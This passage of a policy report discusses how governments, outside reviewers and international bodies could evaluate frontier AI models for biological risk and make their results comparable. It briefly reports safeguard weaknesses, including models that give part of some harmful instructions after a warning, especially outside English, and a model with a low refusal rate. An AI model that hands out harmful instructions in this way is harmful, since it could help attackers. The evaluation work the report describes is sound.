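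Reviewers could also test models without an invitation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends "safe harbors", which would protect outside evaluators from penalties for testing in good faith. At present, a biologist who asks a public model a long series of dangerous questions may lose their account. A safe harbour for biology would need limits, such as requiring researchers to register in advance and hand over hazardous answers, because otherwise a would-be attacker could claim to be a researcher.

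Outside reviewers' findings have been published more openly than the funding might suggest. SecureBio has published its own findings on OpenAI's models, including the low refusal rate of the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and says it kept control of its methods. OpenAI also published UK AISI's caveats about having limited time for testing. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft but not shape the conclusions. They would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else. This is a good rule for biology because it keeps hazardous details private without letting the company decide what the board learns.

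### When one agency sets and applies the standard

Governments can also give one body too many roles. Executive Order 14409, for example, has the NSA's director both set and apply the standard for "covered" models. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the NSA has the authority and technical knowledge to catch an error. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot easily contest the decision, because it may not know the standard.

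The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work almost entirely for the government under long-term agreements. They have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them.

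This would separate the assessors from the companies, but not from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and it sponsors one of the four centres the federation names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. An assessor there might hesitate to tell the NSA that its standard is wrong. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better choice.

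Like the order, the proposal concerns cyberattacks, and the federation chose its four centres for their record in AI and cybersecurity. If the government set up a similar process for biology, it would need different centres. The Energy Department's national laboratories are also federally funded centres, and several have biologists. Los Alamos, one of these laboratories, would have to disclose its work with OpenAI.

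The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. Whether the time is manageable depends on when the assessor starts. In a 30-day evaluation with 20 days for setup and testing, three for discussion and seven for repairs, an assessor that needed a week after the discussion would use up all the repair time. If the assessor worked alongside the testers and read the results as they came in, the delay might be a day or two. The assessor could also review the standard itself between launches, when there is no time pressure. For biology, a second opinion would probably be most useful on the standard, since a badly chosen threshold affects every model that follows.

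### When the reviewers disagree

Dividing the work makes disagreement more likely, and the parties should agree on how to handle it before they have any results to argue about. Some apparent disagreements come from arithmetic. OpenAI and SecureBio both gave Astra SecureBio's virology test, and their published scores differ:

| Score | Treatment of refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unadjusted | Counted as wrong | 55.8% |
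| OpenAI, adjusted | Counted as correct | 63.1% |
| SecureBio | Left out | 57.8% |

The two adjusted scores are 5.3 percentage points apart. Judging from OpenAI's figures, Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. If OpenAI had left those questions out, as SecureBio did, its score would have been about 60.2%. The handling of refusals therefore explains 2.9 points of the gap, and the other 2.4 could come from chance or from differences in the model version or test settings.

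This gap did not matter, because all three scores are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%. When a difference could change the decision, the parties should go through three steps:

1. Rerun the test with shared settings. Both sides use the same version of the model, safeguards, tools, instructions, number of attempts and rule for counting refusals. They can start with a random sample of the questions, which might take two days. If the scores now agree, the disagreement was about method, and the two sides only have to choose the method that fits the threat model.

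2. Bring in a reviewer from neither side. This helps when both sides accept the scores but interpret them differently, for example because one thinks an answer would help a novice and the other thinks a novice could not follow it. The parties should name the reviewer before testing begins, and neither should be the reviewer's main source of income. The reviewer reads a sample of answers without knowing which side said what about them, and has a fixed deadline, perhaps four days. If the dispute involves classified material, the reviewer needs a clearance, so the parties may have to choose someone from another agency.

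3. Record the dissent. Some disagreements will survive, especially those about how much risk is acceptable, which no further test can settle. The side that loses should write a page saying what it believes, how confident it is, and what evidence would change its mind. The people who decide on the release should read that page before they decide, and the public summary should at least mention that it exists.

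The third step, recording dissent, is the easiest to skip, because a company about to launch a product would rather announce a consensus. But writing down a dissent takes very little effort. If a laboratory study six months later finds that novices could follow the answers after all, the next evaluators can use that record to see whose judgement was better and which assumption to drop.

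## Making results comparable across countries

Two competent institutes can give the same model the same questions and still report different scores. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on the same set of school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testers, published the results. The American institute reported 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

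The institutes then read one another's code and transcripts. The differences came from how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and limits on how much the model could write. Once the Singaporean team fixed these problems, its score rose to 96.2%. The same fault in a biology test could make a model look safer than it is, because a grader would fail a correct laboratory protocol if the software cut off the last steps.

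The gap was wider on a reading test, and this time it wasn't caused by a mistake. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 with the British team's basic instructions and 82.7 with the American team's, which were more detailed, asked for step-by-step reasoning and took extra time to refine. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to the most the model can do. A biological evaluation might need either, depending on whether the threat model concerns a novice or someone skilled at using AI.

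### Six choices that change a score

| Choice | How it can change a biology score | What institutes should agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Detailed instructions can draw out ability that a bare question misses | One shared prompt, plus each institute's best one |
| Tools | A model that can search or run software may finish tasks it would otherwise fail | The list of tools, and whether the internet is on |
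| Computing budget | A low limit can stop a model before it finishes | Limits on text, reasoning and number of attempts |
| Refusals | Counting them as wrong makes a cautious model look ignorant | A separate figure for refusals |
| Graders | A biologist and an AI grader may disagree about a partly correct answer | One marking guide, with people checking a sample |
| Model version | An early checkpoint or a compressed copy may perform differently | The exact version, its safeguards and who hosts it |

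It is hard to predict which of these will matter for a given model. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which British, EU and Australian teams gave two models two sets of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. In the main analysis, changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. More randomness in the answers lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of puzzle set mattered most.

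That is fairly reassuring, but the models coped without their usual way of running Python code partly by using much more text, 13 times as much for one model and 120 times as much for the other on the easier puzzles. An institute with a lower text limit might have recorded many of those successes as failures. Doubling the limit barely helped these two models, although other UK AISI work on cyber tasks found higher success rates with higher limits. Institutes therefore need to check how the limit affects each new model.

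How institutes score repeated attempts can matter even more. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. A team that gives credit for any success in ten attempts will report a much higher score than a team that averages the ten. In biology, the better method depends on the user. An expert could often pick the one good protocol out of ten, but a novice probably couldn't, so the average better reflects the help a novice would get.

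Differences in grading can also make results hard to compare. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, compared an AI grader with human graders in ten languages and concluded that people still need to check the subtle cases. In several languages, including Mandarin and Malay, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. One grader might record such an answer as a refusal and another as a failure of the safeguards. The safeguards themselves were slightly weaker outside English, so a Japanese and a British institute that each tested in its own language could get different results and both be right.

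*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES (the renamed International Network), says that evaluators should always mark answers in the same way but may vary the prompts and settings when they want to know the most a model can do. When institutes in two countries run the same biological evaluation, each should therefore report one score from a shared set-up and another from its own best effort. Comparing the shared set-up scores shows whether the institutes measure in the same way, and the higher of the two best-effort scores is usually the better estimate of what the model can do.

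### Telling a real gap from chance

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Institute A gives a model 200 biology questions and reports a score of 60%. Institute B uses 200 different questions of the same kind and reports 68%. To judge whether chance could explain the gap of 8 percentage points, they need its standard error, which indicates how much the gap would typically vary if they repeated the exercise with fresh questions:

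√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about −1 to 17 points. It includes zero, so institute B may simply have drawn easier questions. It also includes differences large enough to matter, so the institutes can't conclude that their methods agree.

Now suppose that both institutes use the same 200 questions and get the same two scores:

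| | B: right | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| A: wrong | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

They got the same result on 160 questions. The whole gap comes from the other 40, of which 28 favour B and 12 favour A. The standard error becomes:

√(40 − 16² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

The interval now runs from about 2 to 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the institutes had used different questions from each other, each would have needed about 470 to get an interval this narrow.

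Sharing questions makes the comparison more precise because a hard question is hard at both institutes, so luck in choosing the questions no longer affects the gap. The gain depends on how often the institutes' results match. If the results were unrelated, they would differ on about 93 of the 200 questions, and sharing questions would not narrow the interval.

Since the model is the same, a real gap means the two set-ups differ, and the institutes can look for the cause by reading the transcripts for those 40 questions. Some disagreements will arise only because the model's answers vary between runs, so each question is worth running several times. Close agreement would not prove that either score is right, because both institutes might be using the same faulty marking guide.

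When the institutes can't share their dangerous questions, they can compare their scores on a shared set of harmless ones. If those scores match, a gap between their scores on the private sets more likely comes from the questions than from how the institutes run tests.

### The International Network

The network that ran the maths exercise has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI hosted that meeting, and NIST says it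 will keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network. The other members presumably promote their own interests too, which is a good reason for the network to publish the methods they agree on.

The network has published three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Subjects | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Maths, reading, and questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
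| Multilingual | Privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| Agents, July 2025 | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Singapore, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |

None of these exercises tested a model for biological risk. The organisers of the multilingual exercise put their test questions online, which would be unsafe with questions about dangerous biology. But they could run an exercise on harmless laboratory work, which would reveal most of the same problems with prompts and graders.

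The United States is also not listed as a participant in the two later exercises, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had built. A biology exercise without the United States would leave out the government closest to most of the leading developers.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the members agreed, such as stating the purpose of a test in advance and reporting the uncertainty in its result. They had not settled how flexible a report template should be, or whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. A test of general knowledge may not need one, but a biology score is very hard to interpret without one because readers cannot tell whose abilities it is supposed to describe.

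UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice guide around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide calls for complete records of the model's outputs, version, host and settings. It is meant for outside testers who use existing question sets with automatic marking. It leaves out safeguard tests, agents, judgements by human experts, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it covers only the cheapest part of a biological evaluation.

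Canada's institute also wrote, for the Seoul meeting, that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive biological test data and details of jailbreaks. Members plan to work next on agents, which will matter for biology as models get better at operating specialised software.

### Testing between pairs of countries

Cooperation between two governments needs fewer permissions than cooperation among ten, and the closest so far is between Britain and the United States. Their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 included biology, but each institute brought its own tests, so it did little to check whether both would get the same score. Most of their published joint work since then has concerned safeguards and cyberattacks. They have also written a paper on how to analyse test records, which NAAIMES recommends to other evaluators. The three institutes found the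 fault in the maths test by reading such records, so this guidance may do more for comparability than another joint score would.

Newer agreements are mostly about building capacity. In June 2026 Britain and Germany promised to share best practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* names Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute as a partner and says the cooperation respects the powers of the EU AI Office. It mentions cybersecurity but not biology.

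Britain had signed a memorandum with Australia a month earlier. According to the Australian Government (2026), the two countries aim to share information on AI capabilities and do joint research on testing, but Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. Britain's technology department, DSIT (2026), cited cyberattacks in particular as the reason for urgency.

Neither agreement commits anyone to a joint biological test. An inexpensive way to start would be for one institute to send a tester to the other. If a British evaluator spent two weeks in Berlin running the same harmless questions on the same model as the German team, both institutes would quickly learn where their methods differ. They could do this before settling the much harder matter of sharing classified or hazardous questions.

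### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

The network hasn't yet tackled biology, but a group of experts outside government has started to. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In 2026 it launched a working group on biological capability evaluations with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, and with technical input from SecureBio. The group, which meets through the AIxBio Global Forum, is to bring together experts from organisations in China, the EU, Britain and the United States that develop or run these evaluations. It has four tasks:

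- Clarify what the evaluations measure, and how their design relates to the threat models behind them.
- Work out when people can fairly compare results from different systems and settings.
- Separate what a result establishes about the ability tested from what it suggests about biological risk.
- Examine how standards of evidence and thresholds for action affect the use of results.

Better statistics can't remove every disagreement between governments. Two governments might accept the same score of 68% and still act differently, because one restricts a model when serious harm is plausible and the other waits for stronger proof. If each published how much evidence it requires before restricting a model, outsiders could at least see that the governments disagreed about how cautious to be, not about the model itself.

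The group will also develop shared terms and a minimum reporting baseline for what evaluators should disclose with a result. NTI's announcement does not list the baseline's contents. A good baseline could fit on a single page and cover the exact model version and its safeguards, the prompts and tools, the limits on computing and attempts, the treatment of refusals, the grader, the number of questions, and a confidence interval. STREAM already includes most of this and much more, but evaluators in four jurisdictions may find a short list easier to accept.

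Adopting the baseline will be voluntary. The group plans to work from published evaluation methods, which keeps dangerous questions out of the discussion. But this means it can learn little about tests that governments keep private, including any that CAISI has run recently on American models.

### What the US-China dialogue covers

Official talks between the United States and China are much less specific. The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University, and agreed in May 2026 to restart them. Reuters reported in *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) that the American side wanted the new talks to cover monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides then proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents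 that threaten national security.

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are almost identical except that Beijing calls the technology AI. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither description mentions biology, testing models or sharing results. Biological risk could still come up in so broad a dialogue, and a government could presumably use the channel to report a biological incident.

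### Whether to exchange technical work with China

The practical argument for exchange between the United States and China is that neither country can contain the danger alone. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, points out that anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, and an attacker could use it anywhere. Goldsmith wants the two countries to develop common norms and would not rule out sharing some intelligence on biological threats. Talks can also serve narrower interests. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, say the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

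In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton argues that states tend to assume the worst of their rivals and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. If the United States shuts China out of a technology that some Americans say could end humanity, Beijing might see this as a threat and become more suspicious of American intentions on biological weapons too. This is a theory about how leaders think, not evidence that China is reconsidering such weapons. If it is right, secrecy about biological testing may be risky, because a rival may mistake defensive work for preparation to attack.

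The main argument against exchange is that evaluation methods are useful to a weapons programme. This applies to the dangerous questions and the records of safeguard failures, and a description of how testers drew out a model's best performance could also help someone get more out of their own model. States have good reason to withhold this material from any rival state.

The other obstacle is mistrust between the United States and China. Lim and Kok describe American accusations that China has stolen AI technology. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. Given this mistrust, each government could suspect the other of publishing only flattering results.

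The objections are much weaker for methods of reporting, statistics and marking, which reveal nothing about how to cause harm. An American and a Chinese team could each download the same open model, give it the same 200 harmless laboratory questions, and examine the questions on which their results differed. Neither would have to hand over a model, and both could rerun the test instead of trusting the other's figures. The comparison would not reveal whether either country has a weapons programme because, as Paxton notes, the use of a biological tool shows very little about the user's intent. But if the teams could not get matching scores on harmless questions, neither government should rely on the other's scores for dangerous ones.

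## Working with the Biological Weapons Convention, the WHO and other international bodies

None of the international bodies in the table below tests frontier models. They have no standing access to unreleased models and no secure facilities for testing them or checking dangerous answers. They are more useful for work that does not require access to a model, such as deciding which outcomes matter most.

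| Body | What it is | Its work on AI and biology | Best use in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty with 190 member countries | Briefings on frontier AI; negotiations on a scientific advisory mechanism | Agreeing on the worst outcomes; reaching nearly every government |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | UN health agency | Guidance on research that could help or harm; an advisory group | Helping countries that have no AI institute |
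| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from every region | A preliminary report that lists biological misuse as a gap in the evidence | Telling governments what the evidence supports |
| International AI Safety Report | Review by more than 100 experts | An assessment of biological risks and safeguards | Collecting findings and spreading methods |
| AIxBio Global Forum | Expert group run by the non-profit NTI | A public statement; working groups on biological tools and on evaluations | Expert judgement on threat models and test designs |
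| INHR/CNAS dialogue | Experts from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States | 20 recommendations to governments | Priorities that experts in rival countries can accept |

### What the Convention covers

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its membership reached 190 countries in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The convention defines a weapon by its purpose and has no list of banned germs or technologies, so it already applies to AI. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) explains that a pathogen designed with AI for hostile use falls under the ban like any other biological weapon.

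Purpose also matters when a government evaluates a model. Officials may study dangerous capabilities to defend against them. But if their scientists made a dangerous organism to check a model's answer, other countries would have only the government's word that the work was defensive. The Convention has no inspectors or other means of verifying compliance, and negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001. Evaluators should therefore use harmless stand-in experiments, which are safer and less likely to look like weapons work.

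The Convention binds governments, while most AI threat models concern individuals or small groups. Article IV connects the two by requiring each member to prevent anyone on its territory from doing what the treaty bans. Members therefore have a legal reason to want to know whether a chatbot makes it easier to develop biological weapons, even if they have nobody who could test it.

Evaluators can already inform the Biological Weapons Convention's member countries through briefings. In February 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the Convention's support unit held an online briefing for them on frontier AI. The speakers listed in UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) came from the EU AI Office, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and the University of Cambridge. None came from an AI developer, UK AISI or CAISI, which have the most direct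 knowledge of the tests.

### The working group's last session

At a conference in 2022, members of the Convention created a working group to strengthen it. The group covers seven topics, including scientific developments and verification, and must report to the next review conference in 2027. For AI, the most useful part of its draft report is a proposed scientific advisory mechanism. The International Science Council (2025) notes that the Convention has relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations for scientific advice, and that this is hardest on countries with few scientists of their own.

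The mechanism would have three parts:

- A Review Group, open to all members, would discuss new science and report every year. The review conference would receive a compilation every five years.
- A smaller Reporting Committee of experts would do more of the technical work. The experts would serve as individuals and would not represent their governments.
- Temporary working groups could study one subject for a fixed time. Methods for evaluating AI models would be a suitable first subject.

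The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, tried out a similar body in Trieste in February 2024, with AI as the subject. According to the partnership, the two-day meeting brought together 38 experts from 32 countries, who stressed that AI trends need continuous review. The exercise did not try to make recommendations, so it did little to test whether such a group could agree on anything difficult.

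Members have also disagreed about whether the scientists would need to reach consensus. CBW Events, which has followed these meetings for years, recorded that some countries wanted consensus reports at a session in February 2026, although many of them accepted that a report could set out opposing views. According to UNIDIR (2026), people with experience of other scientific bodies said at a meeting in August that recording dissent is often more useful. This would suit AI and biology well, because experts who read the same laboratory trial can reasonably disagree about what it implies for the next model, and a report limited to what they all accept might leave out that disagreement.

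By the end of the August session, members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this agreement is provisional, so members are not bound by any part of the report if the whole report fails. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Only the United States did not accept a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without one.

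The final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days left to reach a final agreement. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also said that AI and other advances were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons.

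Even if the session succeeds, the mechanism will not start work immediately. The members' annual meeting, scheduled for 14–16 December, is to set the date of the 2027 review conference. The working group's chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, has suggested finding ways for that conference to put some decisions into effect at once, because they might otherwise have to wait for the next conference in 2032. A developer planning a release in 2027 should use the existing briefings rather than count on advice from the mechanism.

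### The World Health Organization

In 2022 the WHO published a global framework for managing the risks of life-science research, including research that could be used for good or harm. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* describes the 20 experts who advise it on the subject. WHO seeks expertise in AI, among other fields, but most of the members listed specialise in biosafety, public health or related policy. They include people from Nigeria, Uganda, Pakistan and Indonesia, and a scientist from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Members must declare conflicts of interest and may not take instructions from any government. Such a group would be well placed to comment on a threat model, especially if the model overlooks how an outbreak would unfold in a country with few hospitals.

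The WHO can also reach health ministries that have never dealt with an AI institute. Its online tool takes a country step by step through its arrangements for managing biological risk, then produces a risk score and a list of priorities. The WHO has also piloted its framework in Uganda, and its *Piloting of the global guidance framework* mentions AI among the reasons for the work. Neither project measures what a model can do, but if an evaluation found that a model helped novices with laboratory work, a government could use the tool to check how well it oversees its own laboratories.

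Evaluators could also learn from the WHO's work with scientific journals, whose editors must decide how to handle papers that are both valuable and dangerous. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes a September 2025 meeting with publishers about practices such as having authors declare possible risks. An AI institute could ask evaluators for a similar declaration before they publish a test result.

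The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, so the WHO's advice may carry less weight with the US government. That government is the one best placed to influence the leading developers, most of which are American. Developers can still consult the WHO themselves.

### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly established its scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and include two from the United States, two from China, and others from Russia, Iran and many countries without a frontier developer. In its first findings, published in July as the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel concludes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

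The panel cites studies as showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but it lists the actual extent of the biological risk among the questions it cannot yet answer with confidence. That caution is justified, but the claim about expertise is probably too strong, given the gap between the results of the computer studies and those of the largest laboratory trial.

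The panel plans a full report in 2027 and shorter briefs on particular subjects as AI develops, according to the United Nations (2026). A brief on biological misuse could usefully explain to governments why computer tests and laboratory trials give such different results. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it could not tell a country which score should delay a release. It suggests that the UN could host a continuing dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, because existing meetings are partial and irregular.

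The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a narrower base but closer links to the people who run tests. Countries at the 2023 AI summit in Britain mandated the series. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser, and independent experts had full control of the content. The UK government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is inside UK AISI, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. A developer that already works with UK AISI can therefore easily point the writers to its published results. But the report also reviews some of UK AISI's own work, so the writers should look for outside criticism of it.

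Both reports depend largely on what developers and governments publish. If CAISI finds something important about an American model and keeps it within the government, neither group of experts can take it into account.

### Two groups of experts outside government

NTI convened the first meeting of what became the AIxBio Global Forum in 2024 ("AIxBio" refers to the area where AI and biology meet). The forum has more than 25 members, including people from Google DeepMind, RAND and Concordia AI and scientists from Jordan, Nigeria and India, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*. One working group covers biological design tools and another covers risk assessment and evaluations. Teran, writing for NTI, reports that more than 50 experts, some from major AI companies, took part in two working-group sessions.

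In 2025 more than 35 experts signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, developed with the forum. Signatories include Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, the geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. They warn that AI could make biological attacks easier and the worst attacks more harmful, and that it might weaken defences, for example by helping someone evade outbreak detection or checks on DNA orders.

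The scenario they call especially damaging is a sophisticated attacker using AI tools to design a pathogen worse than any natural one. They think such pathogens could become feasible within the next few years unless safeguards improve. Studies of novices provide little evidence about that danger, so anyone who takes the statement seriously should also test how much models help trained scientists and how well the models operate biological software. The statement contains no test results or probabilities. It is evidence of what well-informed people fear, and a developer should not cite it as proof that a particular model is dangerous.

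The INHR/CNAS dialogue produced more practical advice. INHR, a non-profit with offices in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, run the dialogue mainly to discuss military AI. It added a working group on biology in May 2024. The group's 20 recommendations went to the Convention's member governments in December 2025, with endorsements from 14 organisations. Among these are the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and St Petersburg State University. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) asks governments to:

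- start with outcomes that could do severe harm worldwide, whether to people, animals or plants
- make evaluations for these outcomes routine, and consider what should happen when a model shows a worrying capability
- avoid laboratory checks that could create something dangerous, and develop safe substitutes
- test models together with the robots and software they may operate
- name one technical contact point for other governments

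Naming a contact point would take little effort. A developer that found a serious weakness in a model used in 60 countries could send a warning through its own government, which would know whom to contact in the others. The recommendations are not binding and do not necessarily reflect the views of everyone in the dialogue. Still, institutions in China, Russia and the United States were able to endorse the same starting point while their governments disagreed on much else.

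These bodies share some of the same people, so they are less independent of one another than they may appear. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the forum's statement. Maria Espona, an Argentine specialist, contributed to the Trieste trial, advises the WHO and belongs to the forum. Brian Tse of Concordia AI belongs to the forum, signed its statement and spoke at the UNIDIR briefing, and Concordia endorsed the dialogue's recommendations. The overlap helps ideas spread, but a developer that consults all of these bodies will hear from some people several times. It should therefore give the bodies' agreement less weight than it would if they were independent, and look for at least a few biologists who belong to none of them.

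### Is wide membership worth the cost?

One objection to involving so many countries is that hazardous information would spread. Joining the Convention does not prove that a country has peaceful intentions. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of it. If evaluators gave 190 governments a model's dangerous answers, or a precise account of where its safeguards fail, they should expect some of that material to reach people who would misuse it.

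Large bodies also work too slowly for a company with 30 days before a launch. The working group will have spent about 60 days in formal session over four years by the time it finishes. The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but in November 2026 they were still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They now hope to finish by May 2027.

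One argument for involving more countries is that a pandemic would reach those that had no say in how AI models are evaluated. Only one member of the International Network of government testers, Kenya, is in Africa. A person in Lagos or Dhaka could die because officials in Washington and executives in San Francisco misjudged a model's safeguards. Governments that know nothing about the risk are also unlikely to tighten checks on DNA orders or prepare their hospitals, and an attacker could work from any country with an internet connection and a laboratory.

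International bodies with wide membership should not receive hazardous details. They also should not decide whether to release a particular model, since a consensus rule would let any one member block a release for reasons unrelated to biology. They can still discuss which outcomes are worst, because that discussion needs no secret information and can take a year without delaying any product. Including more countries could also change the ranking. A country whose people depend on one or two staple crops might rank a crop disease much higher than an American testing programme that puts pandemics first would.

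Involving these countries only after others have made the important choices would not answer the objection. If developers and institutes want to claim wide support for their priorities, they should publish a draft list of outcomes, invite comments, and explain which comments changed the list. The countries with frontier developers would still decide what to do about a model, and people elsewhere could fairly complain about that, but those people would have had some influence over what the evaluators looked for.

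Some information could also go to a medium-sized group. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel that proposed sharing test results through a network of vetted people, with several levels of confidentiality. This might work for a few dozen specialists whose governments and employers vouch for them. It would be much harder with 190 countries, because somebody would have to decide whom to exclude, and excluded governments would object.

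### What to bring, to whom and when

A developer or institute could follow this schedule. The timings are suggestions, and no treaty or law requires them.

| When | Whom to approach | What to bring | How much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year, before planning tests | AIxBio Global Forum and WHO staff | A draft list of outcomes and threat models | Who might cause harm, and by what general route |
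| While designing a test | The forum's working group on evaluations | The method, marking guide and harmless sample questions | Enough for another team to repeat the harmless part |
| From the first results until release | None of these bodies | Nothing, except in an emergency | Full results go to government partners and vetted evaluators |
| On release | Writers of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel | The public report on the tests | Scores, uncertainty, model version and known limits |
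| Within three months of release | Convention members, through a UNIDIR briefing, and the WHO | A one-page summary and advice on precautions | Plain language, with no dangerous topics named |
| Each December | The Convention's annual meeting | Trends across several models | Public results only |

The first step is also the best time to collect expert judgement. A survey like the one OpenAI used for Astra's thresholds, but run through the forum, could include people from countries where nobody builds frontier models. It would take a few weeks. The developer should report how far the answers differed as well as the average. If most experts choose a threshold near 50% but several choose 20%, whoever sets the threshold should first read the reasons for the lower figure.

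The gap before release is deliberate because the results are still incomplete during those weeks, some weaknesses have not been fixed, and a leak would do the most harm. If a finding requires other countries to act before the public gets the model, such as a common safety measure that no longer works, it should be treated as an emergency. The developer should then tell its lead government agency, which can warn the contact points in other countries without describing how the failure occurs. A release with downloadable weights also justifies an earlier briefing, since nobody can recall the model afterwards. Governments could hear the general conclusions a week or two before such a release.

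The briefing for Convention members should be short, because some delegations have only one person available most of the time, and that person may cover several other treaties. Diplomats need to know who the model might help, how sure the evaluators are, and what a government could sensibly do about it, not a table of benchmark scores. UNIDIR reports that the UN's own scientific advisers found that advice has an effect only after someone translates it for diplomats. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) suggests that non-governmental organisations can help with this translation. They already attend the Convention's meetings, with 30 such organisations and research institutes at the 2025 annual meeting, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025).

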